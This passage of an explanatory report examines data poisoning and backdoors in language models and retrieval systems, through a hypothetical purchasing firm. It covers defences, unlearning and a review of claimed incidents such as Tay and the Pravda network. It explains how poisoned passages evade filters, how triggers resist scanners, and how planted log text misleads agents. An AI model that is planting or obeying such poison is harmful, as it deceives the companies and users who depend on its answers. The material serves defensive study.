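Supporters of the supply-chain view can answer that the methods are unfinished and that the records can cover earlier stages of a model's development. Google (2023) proposes applying SLSA, a standard for documenting how software was built, to machine learning. The program that trains a model would produce a signed record of everything that went into the model. Google argues this could address attacks that signing the finished model misses, such as tampering with the training process.

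Such a record would make the fraud riskier for the contractor. If it showed who had changed each ticket and when, Brackwater could compare the altered tickets with the clerks' originals. Brackwater could also tell whether the developer had trained on the approved dataset or a substitute.

Some of this does not exist yet. OpenSSF considers its format for signing models ready for use but still plans to add details such as the sources of training data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says there is no efficient way to cryptographically tie signed statements about training data to the finished model. Without that link, a dishonest developer could show Brackwater a clean dataset and sell it a model trained on another. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a draft internet standard that would extend such records from training data to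 a model's output.

Even a complete record, like a hash, would not show whether the original text was true. It would help most where an attacker substituted or changed something along the way, and least where an attacker published false text and waited for a crawler to collect it.

### How far the category fits

Malware packaged with a model fits the supply-chain category completely, and Brackwater's existing security team can handle it. Backdoored weights also fit, because the attacker supplies a bad component, but the team would need new ways to inspect it. In both cases, the publisher's identity is important evidence, and checking it is ordinary supply-chain work.

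Poisoned web text resembles supply-chain compromise from Brackwater's side, but less so from the developer's. Brackwater receives a faulty product from a supplier, whether someone broke into the supplier or the supplier collected poisoned text. The developer has no agreement with the millions of people whose text it collects. It can't vet them as Brackwater vets a foundry, or ask each one for an inventory, and an attacker can publish text for it to collect without compromising anybody.

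NIST's classification is somewhat ambiguous about whether data poisoning is a supply-chain attack. Vassilev and colleagues discuss both data poisoning and model poisoning of generative AI under supply-chain attacks, but their index lists only model poisoning under that heading and sorts data poisoning by the harm it causes.

The term "supply-chain compromise" fits least well when the poisoning comes from inside the company. Tolland's false certificate date comes from a supplier, but Eve, the saleswoman who wrote a false report for Copilot to find, was an employee using her own company's shared drive. If her report counted as a supply-chain compromise, the term would cover almost any false document at work.

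Brackwater's procurement office should therefore ask the model's developer who trained it, what data they used, and what records they kept. The office should not accept good answers as proof that the model is clean, because an honest developer could give the same answers about a poisoned one.

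## Can ordinary security controls find poison and undo it?

Besides questioning its model's developer, Brackwater can use controls it probably already has, such as logs of changes to its records and limits on who may edit them.

### Permissions, logs, hashes and reviews

The table shows what five common controls would do for Brackwater's tickets and supplier records.

| Control | What it stops or reveals | What gets past it |
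|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may write | A stranger, or a supplier who tries to edit another supplier's page | Tolland Seals editing its own page; the contractor editing tickets |
| A log of changes | Who altered a record, and when | A false entry that nobody has a reason to look up |
| Hashes | A dataset that someone altered after the publisher computed the hash | Text that was already false |
| Signatures on datasets and revisions | An impostor, or an unsigned change | A false revision signed by someone entitled to make it |
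| Review before indexing | Hidden text, and claims the reviewer can check elsewhere | A plausible claim that the reviewer takes on trust |

Permissions, hashes and signatures check data against a record about the data, such as a list of authorised users or an earlier copy. They don't check whether the data is true, so Tolland's false expiry date passes all three.

A reviewer could catch the date by checking the certifying body's register and the hidden text by reading what the retrieval software extracts, but both take time. If each of Brackwater's 400 suppliers changed something once a month and each check took five minutes, checking would take 400 hours a year. Checking only certificates and bank details, which might change twice a year per supplier, would take about 67 hours.

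A log doesn't prevent problems by itself, but it helps once somebody finds one. If a buyer learns that one of Tolland's dates is false, a clerk can use the log to list everything else Tolland's account has changed.

### The agencies' advice

In May 2025, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint advice from CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and international partners. That advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), largely applies established security controls to the data used to train and run AI. It recommends keeping a ledger of changes that people can add to but not rewrite, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. It also says that if the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the data. The contractor could still add false tickets, but each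 would carry the contractor's signature.

The agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed notes about a file's origin and edits, but caution that these notes alone don't show whether the content is true. They say that text crawled from the web has no trusted curator to notice a malicious edit and no original copy to hash. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it for now, and they call filtering by the makers of large models "a best-effort endeavor".

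In May 2025, the agencies suggested adding clean examples to outnumber a few poisoned ones, so that the model "forgets" them. That advice now looks weaker, because Souly and colleagues later found that a hundred times as much clean data had little effect on how many poisoned examples a backdoor needed. Adding clean tickets might still help against a falsehood with no trigger.

The NSA document also gives a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs that makes an old model less accurate. Slow deterioration suggests drift, while a sudden, dramatic change suggests an attacker. This rule would help detect a flood of nonsensical tickets, but not a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged, or a contractor who adds four false tickets a month.

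### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some protection against poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components.

The article doesn't mention documents that a system retrieves, but it requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs. A thief who used a buyer's password to change a supplier record would fit that description. Tolland might not, because Brackwater authorised it to edit the page. Another paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which could cover a false date whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

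None of this applies yet. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days before then moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI that counts as high-risk because of its role in products already under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. In general, the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date.

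Brackwater's purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 may never apply to it. A version that screened job applicants might well be.

### Rewriting the training data

Since ordinary controls let through false text that someone was authorised to add, some researchers have tried changing the text before a model learns from it. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every example in a fine-tuning set. For each example, a search program found similar but harmless ones, which the rewriting model received with its instructions as a pattern of safe wording to follow.

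The tests covered five backdoor attacks on four models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. Each backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Rewriting the data cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, but only to 40.2% without the harmless examples to follow. The best of the defences that left the data alone, which screens each word as the finished model produces it, cut the rate to 49.0%.

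Rewriting also added fairly little time. In a timing test, it increased the total time for preparing the data, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Screening each word increased the total to almost 34 minutes and would also slow the model every time someone used it.

An attack that works three times in ten is still serious, and the rate after rewriting ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% depending on the model. Poison without a trigger was also a problem. Halloran and Bhatt trained the models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and the models then complied with 57–76% of harmful requests. Rewriting reduced this to 26–35%, but two of the four models had complied with less than 3% before the poisoning.

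Graf and colleagues tested whether rewriting pretraining data, which is usually done to improve the prose, also removes poison. They planted several types of poison in web pages that had already passed quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, while claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. In an attack meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of pages but the harmful answer in 70%.

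The last result suggests that a model trained on the rewritten pages might learn to give the harmful answers even without the trigger. The behaviour would then be easier to notice but still harmful. The researchers did not train a model on those pages to test this.

A good paraphrase preserves meaning, including false claims. If the contractor writes in a ticket that Tolland holds a valid certificate, the rewritten ticket will probably repeat the claim. Rewriting might remove an odd reference code that serves as a trigger, but Brackwater's legitimate tickets are full of order numbers and part codes that the rewriting model would have to keep.

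Graf and colleagues also propose judging web text by where it came from. Developers could strip out comments before processing a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive copies of a page and flag new comments. The researchers have not tested these measures, which are much like the provenance controls a company might apply to its own records.

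### Scanning a finished model

Brackwater can't rewrite the training data of a model it buys, but somebody could examine the model itself. Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising some of their training text, including poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the scanner gets the model to reproduce such text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and internal attention.

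According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models tested that had learned to write insecure code, a behaviour that varies more than a fixed response. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

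Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of clearing all 13.

The scanner may also miss triggers that are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book's title that would not have activated it. This tested the idea that poisoned text will surface by itself, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that an odd reference code would be easier to find than a trigger such as any price quotation above a certain sum.

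A trigger may leave a trace in a model's weights even when an attacker has trained the model to hide it. In all eight models that Khilar trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but stronger false candidates in other parts kept it from ranking first overall. An auditor would not know which part to rely on.

Defenders can also monitor a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors using this method separated normal from backdoored behaviour almost perfectly in models built for testing. Halloran and Bhatt cite later research that found such detectors brittle, with results that depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned, which a defender would not normally know.

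### Filtering what the search finds

Defenders of retrieval systems have another chance to catch poison between the search and the answer. Researchers have studied this stage much more than the protection of the document store. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted 42 papers mainly about planting content before retrieval, but only four mainly about the integrity, provenance or repair of the store. Many defences at this stage assume that poisoned passages look unusual, but newer attacks use fluent text that resembles the other passages.

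These counts measure researchers' attention, not how well companies protect themselves, since routine measures such as tightening permissions on a shared folder rarely lead to papers. But they do mean that a company looking for tested ways to protect the store itself will find few.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three checks on retrieved passages:

- **Grouping.** A second embedding model converts the passages into vectors, and a program sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
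- **Overlap with the question.** Another program discards any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do.
- **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory, and the system discards passages that strongly contradict its answer.

They planted five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and retrieved 50 passages at a time. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 67%, 87% and 64% of the time. With the recommended settings, which use the consistency check only when the other two disagree, the rates fell to 3%, 14% and 4%.

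Most of that improvement came from a simple check for a repeated question, which by itself cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. An attacker can evade this check by rewording the question, and nearly all the reworded passages still ranked among the top 50. With reworded passages, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence and 32% with the grouping and overlap checks. Adding the consistency check lowered the rate to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

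The consistency check has a more basic limit for a company, because a model may have learned who wrote a famous novel but not when Tolland's certificate expired. Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events that happened after their model's training, and the check abstained on all ten. Abstaining is sensible, because a check that guessed would throw out genuine passages. But it leaves the least protection for facts found only in a company's own records, which are often the reason for using retrieval.

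The grouping check wouldn't suit Brackwater's assistant either, because the assistant retrieves only three passages at a time. In tests with five, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time despite the defence, because five passages were too few to form reliable groups. Retrieving more would help if the store contained enough relevant passages.

### Letting the passages vote

A voting defence limits the influence of poisoned passages without having to identify them. The model answers the question once from each passage, without seeing the others, and the system counts the answers. Even a very persuasive passage gets only one vote and cannot discredit the rest.

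Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, of which seven lead to answer A and three to answer B. An attacker who wants B replaces one of the A passages with a planted one. The count is now 6 to 4, and A still wins. Replacing two makes it 5 to 5, and replacing three gives B the majority. In general, if A has *a* votes, B has *b*, and the attacker replaces *r* of the A passages, A wins as long as

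a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b) ÷ 2

Here (7 − 3) ÷ 2 is 2, so the system can withstand one replacement but not two. A planted passage that displaced one of the B passages would change nothing. The formula therefore describes the worst case, which a defender should plan for.

If six of the ten passages are poisoned, the attacker wins by at least 6 to 4, however well-founded the other four are. The system gives each passage one vote, even if one person wrote several of them. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, five planted texts could take all five places and win 5 to 0. Brackwater could allow one vote per author, but only if it kept a reliable record of who wrote what.

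Voting can also fail without an attack. If six old documents give Tolland's former bank account and a new one gives the current account, voting selects the old account. Brackwater's store may also have too few relevant passages for a vote to settle the question. In the earlier example about Tolland's certificate, two of the three retrieved passages contradict each other and the third doesn't mention Tolland, so the vote is 1 to 1. The assistant should then tell the buyer that the passages disagree, which may be the most useful thing it can do.

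RobustRAG, the best-known system of this type, combines keywords from the separate answers and mathematically guarantees its result if the number of poisoned passages stays below a set limit. It calls the model many more times than an ordinary system, which needs one call per question. Bin Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 calls per question for their simplified version.

Answering from each passage alone also makes it harder to combine facts. For example, whether Tolland may supply a pressure part depends on both the policy and the state of its certificate, so answering requires both documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need two passages, Bin Munir and colleagues measured 5% accuracy in one test and 53% in a smaller repeat with the same setting, and could not explain the difference. A better setting gave 67% accuracy and an attack success rate of about 3%, on 30 questions. Some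 configurations evidently lose accuracy, but these tests don't show how much a well-tuned system would lose.

The NSA document similarly recommends having several different models vote on an output. This helps if the poison affects only a minority of them, but models trained on the same web archive could all have learned from the same planted page.

### Removing poison once someone has found it

How hard poison is to remove depends mainly on where it ended up.

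| Where it is | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved document | Correct or delete it, update the index and clear cached answers | Copies in other documents; orders that relied on it |
| An assistant's memory | Delete the false note, or clear the whole memory | The same note in colleagues' assistants |
| Brackwater's fine-tuned model | Return to the purchased model and retrain on cleaned tickets | False tickets that nobody identified |
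| The purchased model | Replace it with a clean version, if the developer has one | Poison that the developer did not find |

A clerk can repair a document in minutes. A cache, which stores recent answers for reuse, needs separate attention because it may still return a false answer after the source has gone. Clearing the whole memory is the surest way to remove a false note, but the buyer loses genuine preferences too. Deleting only the false note keeps the rest, but somebody has to recognise which note is false.

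Restoring an earlier copy of a model also discards what it has since learned from legitimate data, and if the contractor has been adding false tickets for a year, last month's copy is no use. Brackwater can instead start again from the purchased model. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took less than five minutes in Halloran and Bhatt's timing test, so retraining on a few thousand tickets should be affordable. Repeating pretraining would cost a developer far more.

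Retraining can also bring the poison back. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that if some poisoned examples remain unidentified, the new model learns the trigger from them. If Brackwater finds ten of the contractor's 50 false tickets, deletes them and retrains, the remaining 40 could be enough for a backdoor, since some published attacks on small models needed fewer than 25.

### Whether a model can unlearn

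Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as equivalent to a model that never saw those examples. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, where a person asks a company to forget their data and the data to remove is known. After a poisoning attack, the defender usually doesn't have a full list of the poisoned examples.

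*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers, assuming that the owner had identified all the poison. Even then, the methods' success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. When the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer keep the classifier accurate.

Schoepf and Foster designed a method for defenders who have found only some of the poison. They report that it removes poison better than the earlier method it builds on and does less damage to the rest of the model, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.41 percentage points instead of 5.68. This is encouraging for a company in Brackwater's position, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a large language model.

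Direct evidence on language models is mixed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors like those Lasnier and colleagues studied, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into features and found some that signalled the trigger almost perfectly. Disabling those features rarely stopped the switch, although disabling certain others, in the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, sometimes did. Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger therefore doesn't reliably show which part to repair.

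Halloran and Bhatt write that nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that improved removal in the models tested and doesn't require knowing the trigger. The method trains a model to behave well even while a program disturbs its internal activity. This improvement is more useful to a developer, who can test the model again afterwards, than to a customer, who can't tell whether the removal was complete.

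Brackwater may do better to remove every one of its own tickets that the contractor added or edited, if the log shows which those are. It can then restore the clerks' originals where it kept them and retrain from the purchased model. It would lose some useful corrections, but it would not have to work out which 50 tickets were false.

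## Has poisoning happened to companies?

These defences require money and staff time, so Brackwater's managers might reasonably ask whether anyone outside a laboratory has poisoned a company's AI system. Published lists of incidents are a poor guide because they mix successful attacks with failed attempts, experiments and ordinary malware.

A case counts as confirmed only if somebody corrupted data on purpose, an AI system learned from that data or retrieved it, and there is evidence that the system behaved differently as a result. Tests don't count, which rules out the reporter's hot-dog ranking, even though it changed several chatbots' answers. Cases that fall short usually lack evidence that the corrupted data changed the system's behaviour. If Brackwater's assistant started recommending Tolland Seals a week after Tolland edited its page, somebody would still have to show that the edit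 caused the recommendation.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in 2016. Users quickly got it to post antisemitic and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, notes that Tay's "repeat after me" feature made it particularly easy to get the chatbot to post such messages.

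Those posts alone would not be poisoning, because a chatbot that repeats an insult on command hasn't learned anything. But according to the MITRE ATLAS case study, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, users' coordinated abuse also skewed the data Tay learned from, and Tay began using the same language with people who had done nothing to provoke it. On that account, Tay meets the whole standard.

Tay is therefore a confirmed case of poisoning at a company, but it is a weak guide to the danger for Brackwater. Tay learned from strangers in public, within hours, and the result was obvious. Brackwater's assistant learns from tickets that clerks have answered, and a false statement about a seal supplier would not attract public attention.

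### Spam filters and virus scanners

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by regularly reporting huge numbers of their own spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

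These attacks were deliberate and aimed at training data, but Bursztein does not say that any of them let more spam through, and they may well have failed. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing a new filter with the old one on the same mail, and refusing to release a filter that fails on a fixed set of known examples. Together, these measures would give a company a good chance of catching a clumsy attack.

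Another early case involves VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, somebody had used a program called metame to turn one file into many variants. The variants' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time.

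Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study* also reports that several antivirus companies began to classify the variants as ransomware, though most of them would not run. It concludes that the variants poisoned the data that detection models learn from. Neither account gives an example of a detector that then misjudged another file, or explains what the uploader wanted. The labels may also have been correct, since a copy of ransomware can reasonably be classified as ransomware even if it doesn't run.

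A more harmful version would get harmless software labelled as malicious. So far this is only an experiment, in which Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small, malicious-looking patterns to harmless programs so that antivirus products would mislabel them and detectors trained on those labels would learn the mistake.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is the largest campaign that may be aimed at language models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a new language model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year.

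Few people seem to read them. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text to influence chatbots. Its researchers were cautious about the motive and wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. But Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles on the network's German site and concluded that they were mainly for chatbots.

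Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (March 2025) reported that the campaign was working, citing a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that figure, saying that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that identified the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each chatbot every question four times from each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Citations of Pravda sites matter more for poisoning. They appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those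 answers used the citation to support disinformation.

The citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

That is a good argument against the idea that the network has changed chatbots' answers in general. It is less convincing against targeted poisoning, because someone who writes for narrow questions would expect to change only the answers to those questions. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. This matters for companies because most questions about a small supplier fall into a data void, just as hardly anyone except Tolland writes about Tolland's certificates.

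Later tests show how much the result depends on the questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested chatbots on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream news did not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of them. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%. By contrast, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that NDR asked chatbots 30 questions and found Pravda cited in answers to two.

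GDI, a group that studies disinformation, also tried something close to a test of cause and effect by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is small, and other sites may have carried the same claims. But the result means that finding a bad source in the search results is not enough to show that it changed the answer.

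GDI's test also covered state news agencies such as TASS, which publish for human readers. A chatbot that repeats a false TASS report has used bad data, but TASS may not have written it with chatbots in mind. The same uncertainty about intent applies to a study by the British think tank Demos of a sanctioned Russian organisation that presents itself as a human rights group. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of answers from five companies' models used the group's material in ways that could spread its claims, while 52% rejected or rebutted them.

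### Whether Pravda reached the weights

All those chatbots could search the web, so the tests are weak evidence about their training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda pages in the Common Crawl archive, which held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would have made up only 0.002% of it. Alber and colleagues' medical misinformation had an effect at 0.001%, but archived pages still have to pass a developer's filters before they are used in training. The makers of TildeOpen, for instance, removed the network's sites from their data by name.

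DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. Its method requires a large base model, meaning one not yet trained to hold conversations. The best one available, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has training data only up to December 2023, and most Pravda articles were published after that.

The researchers tried older propaganda instead. They gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, which made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Text from a set of pro-Chinese sites never entered the archive, because their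 pages load it with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. Completing the RT article from its first sentence shows that a model can absorb a piece of propaganda, but not that it would assert the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. A model's failure to complete an article is also inconclusive, because it can learn a claim without memorising any one article.

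There is fairly good evidence that the Pravda network's pages reached chatbots' answers through search, in a small share of mostly obscure cases. Nobody has shown that the network changed a model's weights.

### CrowdStrike's script

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike gave a malicious script as an example of poisoning in the wild. A real criminal wrote it to mislead an AI system, so it is more than a proof of concept. But its line claiming there was nothing to see was not training data, and no system retrieved it from a document store. The analyst would have given the script to the AI directly, which makes it prompt injection in NIST's terms. The line is worded as a false statement rather than a command, so a filter for instructions might have missed it. CSO Online does not report that the line misled any AI.

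Vectra AI describes a similar technique that researchers disclosed in August 2026, in which an attacker plants text in the log entries that an AI agent reads when it investigates security alerts. It succeeded 90% of the time against one coding agent. If a criminal used it successfully on a company, the case would come much closer to meeting the standard, because the agent would be retrieving planted text from the company's own records.

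### Other cases that people call poisoning

Several recent incidents appear in discussions of data poisoning but fail some part of the standard.

| Case | What happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | 31 companies tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories | Evidence that anyone received a changed recommendation |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Website owners sent faulty code and text to AI crawlers | A model that learned from it |
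| CoSnitch, 2026 | Researchers planted false memories in Copilot | A real attacker |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A model page on Hugging Face installed a password stealer | Poisoned data; this was malware |
| Malicious dataset, July 2026 | A dataset exploited two flaws to run code on Hugging Face's systems | Any effect on what a model learned; this was an intrusion |
| Exposed registries, 2023 | Researchers found more than 8,000 private software stores open to the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders write to them | A real attacker |

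The registries are an example of how retelling can exaggerate a case. Some of them held AI models, which an outsider could have replaced. Trend Micro, the security company that found them, says its case study is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but Vectra AI points out that MITRE ATLAS records the same case as an exercise.

Automated lists can make this worse. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, links the buttons to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry also classes the attempts as an incident in which harm occurred, though Microsoft reported no victims.

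The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS rates training-data poisoning as "Realized", the highest of three levels, but rates retrieval poisoning and the poisoning of an agent's memory only as "Demonstrated". The "Realized" rating doesn't imply that anyone has poisoned a modern company's assistant, because the case of Microsoft's Tay chatbot alone could justify it.

### One company in four?

One survey suggests that poisoning is common. In September 2025 IO, which sells compliance software, announced that 26% of organisations surveyed in Britain and the United States had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning" within a year. It said hackers had corrupted the data used to train AI systems.

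The full results are in *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025). IO, also known as ISMS.online, paid the research firm Censuswide to ask 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in Britain and 1,001 in the United States, what types of security incident, if any, their business had experienced in the last 12 months. One of the answers was "AI data poisoning", which the report does not define next to the question. The part about hackers comes from IO's description of the term, not from what respondents said about their own cases.

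Chance isn't the problem. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points. The trouble is that nobody checked the answers, and an unchecked answer can badly mislead when the event is rare:

share who say yes = (true share × victims who say yes) + (share not poisoned × non-victims who say yes)

Suppose attackers had poisoned 1% of the companies, all of those companies reported it, and a quarter of the others reported poisoning by mistake. The survey would then show a rate of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.25, or about 26%. It would show nearly the same figure if attackers had poisoned a quarter of the companies and every company had answered correctly.

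Other answers in the survey make a mistake rate of one in four easier to believe. Some 71% of respondents said their business had been fined in the past year for a data breach or a breach of data protection rules. In the previous year's survey, 0% reported no fine, which would mean that every respondent's business had been fined. More respondents reported data poisoning than ransomware (19%), even though ransomware victims receive a demand for money and poisoning usually gives no sign. And 86% felt prepared to detect, resist and recover from data poisoning, which researchers still find very difficult.

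Muncaster's figure can't be used to estimate how common attacks are, because many respondents may have had something else in mind, such as an assistant that gave wrong answers from old files. If so, the figure would support Rob T. Lee's view that pollution is the more common problem.

### What incident responders see

Patrick Fussell of IBM X-Force and David Kasabji, who both investigate break-ins, associate poisoning more with research than with real incidents. Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) draws on casework and other data from the security company, which has more than 625,000 customer organisations. It describes AI as speeding up familiar attacks and calls the evidence of entirely new types "limited rather than absent".

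If the 26% figure were right, about 780 businesses in IO's sample alone would have suffered poisoning in a single year. So many attacks would probably have left more trace in investigators' work. Other surveys don't support the figure either. Vectra AI found that the World Economic Forum's 64-page cybersecurity outlook for 2026 does not contain the word "poison".

Incident responders can also miss poisoning, however, because companies call them when something has visibly gone wrong, such as a locked server or a stolen database. An assistant that slightly favours one supplier would not prompt such a call.

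### Rare or unnoticed

Meyers thinks companies notice the symptoms of poisoning but not the source, and compares them to a homeowner who finds water in several rooms and assumes there are several leaks when it all comes from one pipe. Companies do seem unsure about what has happened to them. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* is based on a February 2026 survey of 681 professionals in security, audit and related fields. However, the survey covered attacks that use AI, not attacks on the data an AI uses.

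How much the lack of public cases tells us depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a fraudster changes Tolland's bank details in Brackwater's store and the assistant puts the false account on an order. Tolland will complain within weeks that it hasn't been paid, and somebody will look for the reason. The false record will still be in the store, perhaps with the name of whoever changed it. If this sort of fraud were common, some cases would probably have become public by now, even though some companies keep quiet. The lack of such cases is reasonable evidence that the fraud is still rare, or at least that criminals find it easier to email a false invoice.

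The lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence that backdoors and small biases are rare, because no payment goes missing and nobody has a reason to complain. The number of such attacks each year could be five or five thousand.

Some poisoning may also go uncounted because companies record it as ordinary error. A Brackwater clerk who finds a wrong expiry date on Tolland's page will most likely just correct it. Even if someone falsified the date, Brackwater will record it as out of date unless the clerk asks who entered it and why.
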